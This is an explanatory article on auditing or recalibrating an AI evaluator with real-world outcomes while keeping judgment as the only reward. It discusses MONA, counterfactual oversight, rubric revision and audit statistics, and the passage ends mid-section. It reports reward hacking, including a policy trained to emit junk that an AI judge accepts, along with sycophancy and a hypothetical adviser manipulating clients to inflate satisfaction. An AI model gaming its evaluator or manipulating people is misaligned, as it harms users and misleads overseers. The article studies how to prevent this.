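# Using real-world outcomes to audit or recalibrate the evaluator of an AI system without rewarding the system for them

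## What does it mean to check the evaluator instead of rewarding the policy?

Developers train many AI systems with rewards, an approach called reinforcement learning. The system produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Researchers call the system being trained the *policy*, meaning a rule that turns a situation into an answer or an action. In chess, the rules of the game determine the score. No such rules exist for savings advice or a plan to launch a product, so a reviewer can judge each answer when the system gives it, or the developer can wait to see what happens and score it by the outcome.

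A family of schemes between these two keeps the reviewer's judgment as the only reward and uses later results to check the reviewer. If answers that the reviewer liked keep turning out badly, the developer corrects the reviewer, and the policy gets no reward or penalty for the results themselves. These schemes are meant to bring real-world results into training without giving the policy a reason to doctor them. This may not work, because the corrected reviewer goes on to train the policy.

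### Rewarding results

*The spectrum* (2022), an essay from Ought, a research organisation working on AI for reasoning, describes both pure schemes for an adviser on business decisions. Under the outcome-based scheme, the developer trains a network on business returns or other long-term measures, and it comes to favour trades, product launches and hires that look good in hindsight. Under the process-based scheme, the network imitates actions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help evaluate them thoroughly in advance. The *realized outcome* is what happened after someone acted on an answer. The *ex ante evaluator* is the person or model that scores an answer before the outcome is known, using only what could be known when the system gave it.

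In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a serious case for rewarding outcomes. They argue that rewards from human "prejudgement" limit what a system can achieve, because it cannot discover strategies that the human rater underrates. They would let a health assistant learn from its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a recipe assistant from whether the user found the cake tasty. They expect such feedback to lead to better help than an expert's opinion of the recipe would.

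Luck is the least serious problem with such rewards, because the errors it causes average out over many cases. Suppose a sound decision succeeds seven times in ten and a poor alternative succeeds five times in ten, and the developer scores each by a single result. The sound decision scores higher only when it succeeds and the alternative fails, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The poor decision scores higher with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the two tie half the time. A reward for results therefore penalizes the sound decision three times in ten, even though nobody did anything wrong.

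But averaging requires many cases, and each case takes time. It may take a year or more to tell whether advice on savings was good. Silver and Sutton themselves point out that a new drug needs real trials, which cannot be done quickly. For forecasts over decades and for government policy, Ought describes gathering outcome data as "somewhere between expensive and impossible".

No amount of data removes the incentive to manipulate. A developer can reward only an *outcome record*, which is a measurement of the realized outcome, such as a satisfaction report or a sales figure. The record may differ from the real benefit, and training on the record favours whatever raises it. *Manipulation* means raising the record in ways that the designers would reject if they saw them, such as pressure, deception or tampering with the measurement. Ought expects that a capable enough system will eventually corrupt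 an institution or compromise a sensor if that is the easier way to get a high evaluation. This is a case of *reward hacking*, which *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines as earning a high reward in a way that the designer would object to if they understood it.

### Rewarding judgment

An ex ante evaluator avoids most of this. The score arrives at once and doesn't depend on chance, and a policy that isn't rewarded for satisfaction reports gains nothing by inflating them. But the evaluator's mistakes go uncorrected. If a reviewer overrates confident prose, the policy will learn to write it, and nothing in the training will show that the clients did badly. Human raters have such weaknesses. Farquhar and colleagues mention sycophancy, where a chatbot gets good ratings by agreeing with its user instead of telling the truth.

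In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied how a policy comes to exploit an evaluator's mistakes. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as its only source of reward. The judge compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. Some judges will accept a lone opening brace, or the bare words "Thought process:", as a correct solution. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to produce junk like this, always on the hard problems. This pattern comes from the training algorithm, which samples eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Most genuine attempts at a hard problem fail, so a junk answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded answer in its group and is strongly reinforced.

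Higher accuracy did not prevent a judge from being exploited. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges, and the policy exploited the more accurate one (0.979 against 0.933) in all three hard-problem runs and the less accurate one in only one. The untouched model produced junk in just 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so the researchers first planted the junk patterns in its fine-tuning data. Three control runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. The result is therefore good evidence of what happens in training once the policy has found a flaw in the judge, but weaker evidence of how often a policy will find one.

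Not every evaluator error does harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of policy gradient, the main way of training language models by reinforcement learning. It shows that scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up learning, because it steers the policy away from mediocre answers. An evaluator's average error is therefore a poor guide to the damage, which depends on which answers the errors make more likely.

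Lyu and colleagues checked their evaluator against a second, rule-based checker, which let them tell junk from real solutions. The policy never saw this checker and got no reward from it. Such checking is easy in mathematics, where the checker is quick and almost always right. For advice or plans, the nearest substitute is often the actual outcome, which is slow and noisy, and which the advice itself may have influenced.

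### Why the reviewer should not see the result first

People are bad at judging a decision once they know its result, which is a problem if the reviewer waits for the result before judging. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one pair of cases, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The same students rated the same decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

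Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the students rated a choice 0.70 points higher on average when it succeeded. They had every relevant fact that the physician had, so the outcome gave them no more information about the quality of the choice. Baron and Hershey suspect that outcomes affect ratings partly by shifting attention, so that a death during surgery makes the risk of death seem a stronger argument against operating.

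The sample was only twenty students, and many of them remembered and repeated their earlier rating, which probably shrank the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation cases with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The gap in ratings between the success and failure versions grew to 0.77–1.1 standard deviations. Even participants who said outcomes should not count showed a gap of 0.64.

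A reviewer who knows the result, then, lets luck affect the score again. Yet Baron and Hershey also describe a proper use for results. Someone who knows nothing about a deck of cards can learn the share of red ones by drawing from it, and outcomes can similarly change beliefs about the probabilities in similar situations. This works only over a series of similar decisions. One client's loss doesn't justify marking down the advice that client received, but the losses of a thousand clients may well justify changing how the reviewer scores that kind of advice.

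### The loop

The hybrid schemes build on that difference. In their basic form they run through five steps.

1. The policy answers a question or proposes a plan.
2. The ex ante evaluator scores the answer without knowing any result.
3. The score, and nothing else, trains the policy.
4. Later, the developer looks up the outcome records for a sample of past answers and compares them with the scores.
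5. The developer corrects the evaluator where scores and records disagree, and the corrected evaluator scores the next round of answers.

Step 4 is an *outcome audit* and step 5 is *recalibration*, which can range from slightly adjusting the scores to retraining the evaluator. Some designs skip step 5 and use the audit only to accept or reject a finished model.

Judgment and outcomes can also be combined in other ways. In Ought's intermediate version of the business adviser, the system imitates actions that people chose in advance, and a predictor of long-term metrics picks among several that look about equally good. Silver and Sutton sketch a system whose reward comes from measured signals such as heart rate and exam results, while users' satisfaction adjusts how the reward function combines them. Their system uses human feedback to correct a reward based on outcomes, whereas the five-step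 loop uses outcomes to correct the evaluator whose judgment supplies the reward.

Researchers disagree about how much contact with outcomes is safe. Ought thought the world would likely be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of optimization on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues are stricter. In their method, MONA, the policy learns from *approval*, a reward equal to an overseer's opinion of an action, and they want that opinion to be formed without using the action's actual results. A recalibrated evaluator falls somewhere between these positions, because no answer's score depends on its own result, but later scores depend on the results of earlier answers.

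### A savings adviser

In a hypothetical case, a firm trains a model to advise savers. A reviewer scores each piece of advice from 0 to 1, estimating the share of clients it will serve well. After a year the firm asks its clients whether they are satisfied, and the share who say yes is the outcome record.

The model can give plain advice, in which it lays out the options and their risks, or pressing advice, in which it talks clients into feeling well served, for instance by praising their judgment and playing down the fees. The reviewer notices some of the pressure and lowers the score for it. All the figures are made up.

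| Style of advice | Reviewer's score | Satisfied after a year | Really better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pressing | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The figures are invented, but researchers already measure this behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with human participants in finance, health and public policy, across the UK, the US and India. The experimenters recorded a model's propensity to use manipulative cues separately from its efficacy, meaning how far participants' beliefs and behaviour changed. The savings firm would need both measurements to fill in its table with real figures, but it has only the reviewer's scores and the satisfaction reports, which don't show who is really better off.

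If the firm rewarded client satisfaction, the model would learn to give pressing advice, which scores 0.75 on satisfaction against 0.60 for plain advice, and only 40 of every hundred clients would benefit. If the firm rewards only the reviewer's score, the model learns to give plain advice, which the reviewer scores at 0.70 against 0.50 for pressing advice, and 60 of every hundred benefit. Compared with these benefit rates, the reviewer's scores are 0.10 too high for both styles, but they still rank plain advice above pressing advice.

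The firm's auditor, however, has only the satisfaction reports. Compared with those, the reviewer's scores look 0.10 too high on plain advice and 0.25 too low on pressing advice, so a conscientious auditor would want to correct both.

Daniel Filan's interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* raises a similar worry. Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, describes a spectrum of how much approval depends on real outcomes. Filan had imagined a reviewer who foresees a pleasing result but misses the bad way in which the system would bring it about. Lindner says that in this case the outcome reward is "leaking into the approval feedback". The same thing might happen through corrections made after the fact. An *outcome leak* occurs when a policy regains an incentive to produce favourable outcome records, even though it is never rewarded for them directly. For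 the savings firm, the question is whether the model can learn to give pressing advice even though it is never rewarded for satisfied clients.

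## What changes in each design when an outcome arrives?

When the satisfaction reports come in, the savings firm has to decide what to let them change. It could record how far off the reviewer's scores were without changing the reviewer, or it could retrain the reviewer on the reports. The table sorts the options into six designs, and a firm can combine several.

| Design | What the developer does with the outcome record | Who or what sees it | What can reach the policy |
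|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy report | Compares it with the earlier score and reports the error rate | The developer | Nothing, unless someone acts on the report |
| Score correction | Refits a formula that turns raw scores into corrected ones | The fitting program | A few numbers |
| Rater weights | Gives more weight to raters whose scores agreed with it | The weighting program | About one number per rater |
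| Rubric revision | Passes on cases of disagreement to someone who rewrites the scoring criteria | The person or model that rewrites them | A page or so of instructions |
| Retraining | Adds it to the training data of the rater or the consequence model | The training algorithm | Anything the retrained model can represent |
| Acceptance test | Uses it to deploy or reject a finished model | The developer | One yes or no per model |

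The amounts in the last column differ enormously. If the firm has three reviewers and sets their weights in whole percentages that add up to 100, there are 5,151 possible settings, so one audit can pass on about 12 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A correction that assigns a value from 0.00 to 1.00 to each of ten score bands can carry up to 67 bits. A retrained model with billions of parameters can hold far more information than any audit could collect.

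The kinds of changes a design rules out matter more than the number of bits. One bit is enough to teach the policy the wrong style, because it can settle whether pressing advice should score above plain advice.

### Christiano's random labels

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had earlier proposed checking a random sample after the fact, in a scheme called *counterfactual oversight*. The Arbital essay *Human in counterfactual loop* describes the scheme for systems that trade assets or operate heavy machinery, often too fast for a person to approve each action.

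1. The system predicts what a human overseer would say about a decision and acts on the prediction.
2. A biased coin comes up heads with a tiny probability, say 0.001%.
3. On heads, the overseer receives the context and gives a judgment, possibly long after the decision. On tails, nobody looks.
4. The judgments serve as training data for the predictor.

At that rate a million decisions need about ten judgments, and the overseer can spend hours on each. Christiano's earlier Arbital essay *Approval directed agents* describes the same kind of agent without the coin. That agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate highest after long consideration.

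A companion essay, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains the guarantee that the coin provides. After the system has acted, the developer flips the coin to decide whether to label the case. The system can't predict the result, so the labelled cases can't differ systematically from the rest. Formally, P(*x*, *a* | *L* = 1) = P(*x*, *a* | *L* = 0), where *x* is the situation, *a* is the action and *L* is 1 if the case gets a label and 0 if it doesn't. A system that behaves well on the labelled cases must also behave well on the others, because it can't treat them differently.

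This guarantee is about averages, and a small sample can easily miss a rare fault. If the system goes wrong in 1% of a million decisions, ten decisions picked at random for judgment have less than a 10% chance of including any of the 10,000 bad ones.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the overseer's own mistakes. The label is the overseer's judgment, and the delay only gives the overseer time to think. If the overseer overrates pressing advice, random labelling will teach the system the same error. An outcome audit also draws cases at random, but it looks up the result of each one, whereas Christiano's scheme uses the overseer's opinion. The audit's sample represents all the advice only if the firm obtains a record for every case it draws, and the clients who have left and don't answer may be the dissatisfied ones.

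### Measuring the judge and leaving it alone

Some companies already compare an AI judge's earlier verdicts with later results. AgentX, a platform for evaluating AI agents, can receive data from an incident tracker or a customer database about what happened after a conversation. The software looks up the verdict the judge recorded at the time. It then calculates how often the judge passed answers that turned out badly and how often it flagged answers that turned out fine.

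These reports aren't a random sample, because when a judge passes a bad answer and nobody complains, there is no report. AgentX therefore adds a queue of conversations that raised no alarm for people to label by hand, which makes human judgment the standard again.

Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends a more reliable comparison, using data from the company's A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get different versions of a product. Teams can run their AI judges on that data and check whether the version the judge preferred also did better with users. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed from the start. Such checks are needed because teams at Spotify roll back about 42% of launched experiments after a secondary measure such as session length or retention gets worse, and no offline evaluation had flagged those cases. Netflix has made a similar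 check on the judge that scores its show synopses. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge's scores correlate with how often viewers choose a title and how often they abandon it.

A report of this kind changes no score. But engineers read it, and whatever they then fix falls under one of the other designs.

### Correcting scores and weighting raters

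The smallest correction leaves the reviewer unchanged and converts its scores. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, score every answer with a cheap AI judge, obtain expensive labels for a small share of the answers, and fit a non-decreasing curve that predicts the expected label from the judge's score. They built the method to compare finished systems, and in their tests the expensive labels came from a stronger model, GPT-5, standing in for real outcomes. But a developer could use the same kind of curve to convert a reviewer's scores before training a policy on them.

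In the savings figures, pressing advice has the lower score but the higher satisfaction rate (0.75 against 0.60), so an exact fit would break the rule that the curve may never fall. With equal numbers of reports on both styles, the closest permitted fit gives each of them 0.675. This removes the policy's reason to prefer plain advice without giving it a reason to prefer pressing advice.

That protection disappears once the correction can depend on anything besides the score. Landesberg and Narayan offer a version that also uses features such as response length, since judges often favor long answers. If pressing advice tends to be longer, length would distinguish the two styles, and pressing advice could end up with the higher corrected score.

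Fixed rater weights have a similar limit, because satisfaction reports can change only how much each reviewer's scores count. If every reviewer scores plain advice above pressing advice, any weighted average of their scores will too.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) describes a more flexible jury, whose members and weights change from one text to the next. Trained models predict how reliable each AI judge will be on a particular text, and the few judges with the highest predictions score it, weighted by those predictions. Such a jury can rank two texts in the opposite order from the one all its members agree on. Suppose a lenient judge gives plain advice 0.9 and pressing advice 0.8, and a strict judge gives them 0.5 and 0.4. Both prefer the plain advice, but if the strict judge has most of the weight on plain advice and the lenient judge has most of it on pressing advice, the pressing advice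 gets the higher score.

Reweighting may also achieve little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that panels of AI judges weighted by their measured accuracy did worse than the best single judge on three benchmarks. Judges that make the same mistakes can't correct one another, however the developer weights them.

### Rewriting the rubric

A rubric is the written list of criteria that a judge applies, often with a weight for each. In *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used customers' payments to revise the rubric of an AI judge at a Chinese matchmaking platform. The platform sells subscriptions to parents seeking partners for their adult children, and the judge scores its sales conversations from 1 to 5 on each of seven qualities.

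The researchers studied 60 conversations by human agents, 25 of which ended in a payment. Finding out what the customer needs correlated with payment at 0.37 and good pacing at 0.35, while remembering what the customer had said earlier hardly correlated (0.02). A pilot with 14 conversations had already suggested doubling the weight of pacing to 40% and dropping memory to zero. On the 60 conversations, the revised weights raised the correlation between total score and payment from 0.27 to 0.35. The gain is modest and the sample is small. The result also does not yet show whether an agent that paces its conversations better will sell more, because customers who were willing to buy anyway may make an agent's pacing look good.

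Payment records can also differ a good deal from how much the customer benefited. Chen and colleagues report that human agents all used claims of scarcity to hurry customers once the conversation turned to price. Some customers were elderly parents who bought on impulse late at night, and half of the successful conversations they examined showed a loss of trust after the purchase. The rubric penalized urgency only when the agent also overrode a refusal. The researchers added a separate rule that a conversation can't score above 2.4 in total if the agent keeps selling after three refusals, and no payment data can lift that cap.

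AgentX automates the rewriting. It collects cases in which the judge disagreed with a later report and generates new criteria from them. The judge then applies the new criteria to those cases and to a control set that the old criteria had got right. In the documentation's example, the new version corrects three of five mistakes and preserves four of five correct verdicts, a net gain of two. AgentX does not publish criteria that do worse unless the user forces it to. This guards against a rewrite that fits only a handful of cases. But both sets are scored on the assumption that the reports are correct, so criteria that favor pressing advice would pass if satisfied clients had supplied the reports.

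Unlike a retrained network, a rubric can be read. A firm that finds "reassures the client about fees" among the rubric's new criteria can ask where that criterion came from.

An evaluator's words can also reach the policy directly, through its prompt. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges at Netflix that check short texts explaining why the service recommends a title. When a judge rejects a text, the judge's stated reason goes into the generator's next prompt, up to three times. A change to the rubric can therefore alter what the generator writes without any training.

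Netflix's software retunes the rubric when the judge's agreement with human raters, who label about 300 explanations a week, drops too far. A person then reviews the result. Viewers' behavior plays no part in these revisions. Netflix measured viewing in a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members, but used the test to evaluate the feature.

### What drives rubric revision during training

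Researchers have also begun to revise rubrics while the policy trains, because fixed rubrics are prone to reward hacking. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 training answers that a judge had credited with meeting a criterion and deleted the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had credited before the deletion, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. Three recent systems try to reduce such errors, but none of them uses real-world outcomes to do so.

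*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric at every training step. An AI judge compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. If the policy's answer exploits a loophole in a criterion, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that violates a prohibition scores zero. If the judge finds no loophole, it turns the main difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion. Each revision therefore depends on the judge's assessment of the two texts.

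*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to the reviser. A model diagnoses each training answer and stores the diagnosis. Before each revision, the system retrieves recent summaries and similar past cases, including earlier edits to the rubric. This made the revisions less likely to swing back and forth. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the trained policy scored 41.6%, against 38.8% for the best competing method. The diagnosing model sometimes has the correct answer, which is the closest any of the three systems comes to an outcome. But a correct answer exists before the policy writes anything, and the policy can't influence it.

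MetaRubric updates the weights of its criteria separately from their wording. After each stage of training, a grading model measures how often the policy fails each group of criteria, and groups with above-average failure rates gain weight. The logarithm of a group's weight rises by η(*L* − *L̄*), where *L* is the group's failure rate, *L̄* is the average over groups and η is a step size. With η = 1, a group that fails half the time when the average is 30% gains about 22% in weight, before Fan and Yoon apply limits that keep minor criteria from overtaking essential ones. A change in wording must improve agreement with a reference panel on held-out answers and pass a separate review that checks that the requirement is unchanged. Satisfaction reports could replace the panel, and the review would still stop them from adding requirements.

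Fan and Yoon also retrained a model from scratch with the final rubric alone. Its accuracy on difficult medical conversations was 9.04%, barely above the untrained model's 8.83%, while the policy that had trained alongside the changing rubric reached 13.02%. Each figure comes from a single training run. If the pattern holds, an inspector who reads only the final rubric will miss much of what the policy learned from the revisions. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that systems which update rubric and policy together risk feedback loops and criteria that gradually drift.

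### Retraining the evaluator or testing the finished model

Retraining places the fewest limits on what outcomes can change. The developer adds each answer and its outcome record to a data set and trains the rater to predict the record, or trains a consequence model that the rater consults. In *RLAnything* (2026), the evaluator learns by reinforcement. It labels a step in a task as good (+1) or bad (−1), and its reward is that label multiplied by the step's overall value, which is between −1 and 1. If the value is −0.6, labeling the step good gives a reward of −0.6 and labeling it bad gives 0.6. The updated evaluator then supplies the policy's training signal, and the policy's new attempts become the evaluator's next training data.

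Such an update can change how the reviewer ranks plain advice against pressing advice. If the savings firm trains a consequence model on its reports, an accurate model will predict more satisfied clients for pressing advice than for plain advice. Whether the ranking changes then depends on how much the reviewer relies on that prediction.

An acceptance test lets outcomes change only the decision to deploy. The developer trains the policy on the reviewer's scores, tries the finished model on a limited group of users, and keeps or discards it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a reward model, used it to train AdLlama, a model that writes advertisements, and then ran A/B tests. A single pass-or-fail result adds one bit of information about outcomes to the choice of model, but a developer who keeps retraining until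 a model passes adds another bit with every attempt.

### Where the outcome enters the reward

Letting raters learn the result before scoring is a different scheme. If those scores were used in training, the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey measured would directly affect the reward. Showing raters a simulated result, as some experiments do, also changes what they score.

The schemes differ in whether the reward for an answer would change if only what happened afterwards were different. In the six designs it wouldn't, because the policy has already trained on the score by the time the outcome arrives. Christiano's scheme is a borderline case, because the overseer may judge a decision long after it was made and could have learned the outcome by then. A developer who wants an ex ante judgment has to show the overseer only the information that was available when the system acted.

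Reusing old data can accidentally reward the policy for outcomes. Suppose the firm corrects its reviewer with last year's satisfaction reports, rescores last year's advice with the corrected reviewer, and trains the policy on that advice again. Each piece of advice then gets a reward that depends partly on its own result. If the correction is simple and based on thousands of reports, each report has a tiny effect, but a large reviewer model retrained on the reports may memorize individual cases. The firm can avoid this by using the corrected reviewer to score only advice whose results weren't used in the correction.

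## How many outcomes are needed to correct an evaluator's scores?

The number of outcomes needed depends on how detailed the correction is. A thousand outcomes can show whether an evaluator's scores are too high on average, but they are far too few to correct the scores separately for each of fifty kinds of question. They also may not include any cases of a rare harm.

Suppose the savings firm's model has given 50,000 pieces of advice and the reviewer has scored all of them. The firm picks 1,000 (2%) at random and finds out a year later whether the client who received each one is satisfied.

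### The average error

Among the 1,000 audited answers, the reviewer's average score is 0.700, but only 586 clients are satisfied. The scores were therefore 0.114 too high on average. The average score over all 50,000 answers is 0.695, so the firm estimates that 0.695 − 0.114 = 0.581 of all its clients are satisfied. In symbols,

estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *sᵢ* + (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *sᵢ*),

where *sᵢ* is the score of answer *i* and *yᵢ* is 1 for a satisfied client and 0 otherwise. The first sum runs over all *N* answers and the second over the *n* audited ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that an estimate of this kind is unbiased for yes-or-no outcomes at any sample size, which means that its chance errors cancel out over many repeated audits. The scores needn't be good for this to hold. As van der Laan and van der Laan (2026) explain in *"Calibeating"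 Prediction-Powered Inference*, bad scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as nobody adjusted them using the same outcomes.

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error. For a share *p* measured on *n* random cases, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is largest when *p* is one half. With 1,000 outcomes it is at most 0.016, and about 95% of such audits come within two standard errors, or 0.03, of the truth. An average error of 0.114 is therefore clearly not due to chance alone, but the audit could easily miss an average error of 0.01.

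If the firm splits the same 1,000 outcomes across 50 kinds of question, it has 20 for each, and the standard error grows to 0.11. Even if the reviewer were right on average about every kind, two or three of the 50 would look wrong by more than 0.22 by chance. To know each kind as precisely as the overall average, the firm would need 1,000 outcomes per kind, which means auditing all 50,000 answers.

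Rare harms are even harder to measure. If one answer in 1,000 ruins a client, a random audit of 1,000 answers misses every such case with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The firm needs about 3,000 outcomes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

An average can also hide errors that cancel. Compared with the satisfaction reports in the savings table, the reviewer scores plain advice 0.10 too high and pressing advice 0.25 too low. If five answers in seven are plain and two are pressing, the average error is zero. No number of outcomes will then reveal these errors unless someone analyzes the two styles separately.

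### How much the reviewer's scores help

The firm has scores for 49,000 answers that it didn't audit. They make the estimate more precise only if they predict the outcomes.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates the gain for a two-stage design. An AI model rates every case, and human experts review a random subset. The experts' ratings are the standard here, but the same arithmetic applies to outcomes. Let *n*\* be the number of reviews the study would need without any AI ratings, π the share of the *N* cases that the experts review, and *R*² the share of the variation in expert ratings that the AI ratings explain. The two designs are equally precise when

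*N*/*n*\* = 1 + (1 − *R*²)(1 − π)/π.

If the study would otherwise need 200 reviews and *R*² is 0.7, then 65 reviews are enough alongside 2,000 AI ratings. Adding more AI ratings soon stops helping, because the number of reviews needed can never fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here. *R*² has to come from a pilot study, and Kim warns that an overestimate leads to too few reviews. If the true value were 0.4, the 65 reviews would be equivalent to only about 106 reviews without AI ratings, instead of the intended 200.

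Scores will usually have a much lower *R*² for outcomes of advice than for expert ratings, because what happens to each client depends so much on luck. In the savings table, 60% of clients are satisfied with plain advice and 75% with pressing advice. If the model gives both equally often, even scores from a reviewer who knew both rates exactly would explain less than 3% of the variation in satisfaction between clients. By Kim's formula, 1,000 outcomes combined with 50,000 such scores are about as informative as 1,026 outcomes alone.

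The firm's actual reviewer gives the lower score to the advice with more satisfied clients, so adding its scores makes the standard error about 5% larger than averaging the 1,000 outcomes alone. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a larger effect when it compared AI judges with workers' ratings. For judges whose scores correlated weakly with those ratings, the full correction gave estimates that varied up to 1.8 times as much as estimates from the ratings alone. Weighting the judge's scores by how closely they tracked the ratings brought this ratio to between 0.96 and 1.02, which removes most of the loss of precision but leaves almost no gain.

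### Auditing some answers more often

A firm may want to audit a larger share of its risky advice. Suppose 5,000 of the 50,000 answers concern pensions, and the firm audits 500 of these and 500 of the other 45,000. The reviewer's scores turn out to be 0.20 too high on pensions and 0.05 too high elsewhere. A simple average over the audited cases gives 0.125, which overstates the error across all the advice because pensions make up half of the audited cases but only a tenth of the answers.

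The remedy is to divide each audited error by the probability that the firm would audit that answer. Each pension case then counts for 10 answers and each other case for 90, and the average error comes out correctly at 0.065. The general estimate is

(1/*N*) Σ [*sᵢ* + *aᵢ*(*yᵢ* − *sᵢ*)/π*ᵢ*],

where *aᵢ* is 1 if the firm audits answer *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and π*ᵢ* is the probability of auditing it.

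The estimate is most precise when the audit probability is proportional to the typical size of the reviewer's error. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 cases, where AI ratings explain 80% of the variation in one group and 30% in the other. To match the precision of 200 reviews without AI ratings, the best plan takes 33 reviews from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Reviewing both groups at the same rate would take about 101, only slightly more. A bad split, with 150 reviews in the first group and 45 in the second, takes 195 for about the same precision.

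However, nobody knows the size of the errors in advance. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) propose collecting outcomes mainly where the predicting model is uncertain. This can make the estimate less accurate when the model is confident but wrong. If the firm audits an answer that had a one in 1,000 chance of being selected, that answer counts for 1,000 answers. A full-point error on it then moves the estimate for all 50,000 answers by 0.02, which is more than the standard error of a simple random audit.

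In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate using a Pew Research Center post-election survey. With a model trained on little data, sampling where the model was uncertain did worse than sampling everyone at the same rate. Their solution blends the two sets of sampling probabilities and moves closer to equal rates when the error estimates are unreliable. This is a good approach for checking an evaluator, because an audit most needs to find the mistakes that nobody suspects.

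### Clients who never answer

These calculations assume that the firm gets an outcome for every answer it picks. Suppose instead that only 700 of the 1,000 clients reply, and 490 of those (70%) are satisfied. If all 300 silent clients are dissatisfied, the satisfaction rate for the whole sample is 49%, and if they are all satisfied, it is 79%. This 30-point range is much wider than the 3-point margin from sampling, and a larger audit with the same response rate won't narrow it.

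Weights can help here too, but the firm can only estimate the probability that a client replies, whereas it chose its audit probabilities. If 80% of older clients reply and 40% of younger ones do, it can give each younger client's reply twice the weight of an older client's. This works only if the younger clients who reply are as satisfied as those who don't. If dissatisfied clients of every age close their accounts and ignore the survey, the weighted figure will still be too high.

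A better approach is to phone 60 of the 300 silent clients, chosen at random. If the firm reaches all 60, they can represent the whole group, and the standard error of the combined estimate is about 0.023. This is larger than the 0.016 of a complete audit, but the firm no longer has to guess about the 300.

### Correcting high and low scores differently

Subtracting the average error shifts every score by the same amount. If a reviewer is roughly right about poor answers but much too generous to good ones, the correction has to depend on the score. *Isotonic* recalibration does this by fitting a curve that never falls as the score rises, like the one Landesberg and Narayan use.

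The method starts from the observed satisfaction rate at each score and moves upward. Whenever a rate is lower than the one before it, the method merges the two groups and gives both their joint rate, and it repeats this until the rates never fall. Here are the 1,000 audited answers again, with 200 at each score:

| Reviewer's score | Satisfied clients out of 200 | Observed rate | Corrected score |
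|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 116 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| 0.70 | 104 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 132 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 144 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The rate drops from 0.58 to 0.52 between the second and third rows, so the method merges them into a single rate of 0.55 (220 satisfied clients out of 400). Each observed rate has a standard error of about 0.035, so the drop may well be due to chance, and merging avoids treating it as real. If the drop is real, merging hides it, as it would with plain and pressing advice.

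Isotonic recalibration needs a fair amount of data because the curve it fits can bend at any score. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, advises against using it with far fewer than 1,000 cases because it tends to fit the noise. For small samples, van der Laan and van der Laan suggest linear calibration, which multiplies every score by one number and adds another. With 20 outcomes for each of its 50 kinds of question, the firm couldn't sensibly fit a separate isotonic curve to each kind.

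The fitted curve always looks right on the cases used to fit it. The corrected scores in the table average 0.586, which is exactly the satisfaction rate in the audit, but the two would match whatever the outcomes had been. To test the curve, the firm needs outcomes that weren't used to fit it. It can set some aside, or divide the audit into parts and test a curve on each part after fitting it to the others.

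### A test with an expensive judge in place of outcomes

Landesberg and Narayan combined these methods in their Causal Judge Evaluation experiments. They took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous language models, and had five systems answer each one. The base system was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a second run of the same system, a larger Llama model, the base model with different instructions, and a version told to give confusing, low-quality answers. GPT-4.1-nano scored every answer, and GPT-5 supplied the labels at about 16 times the price.

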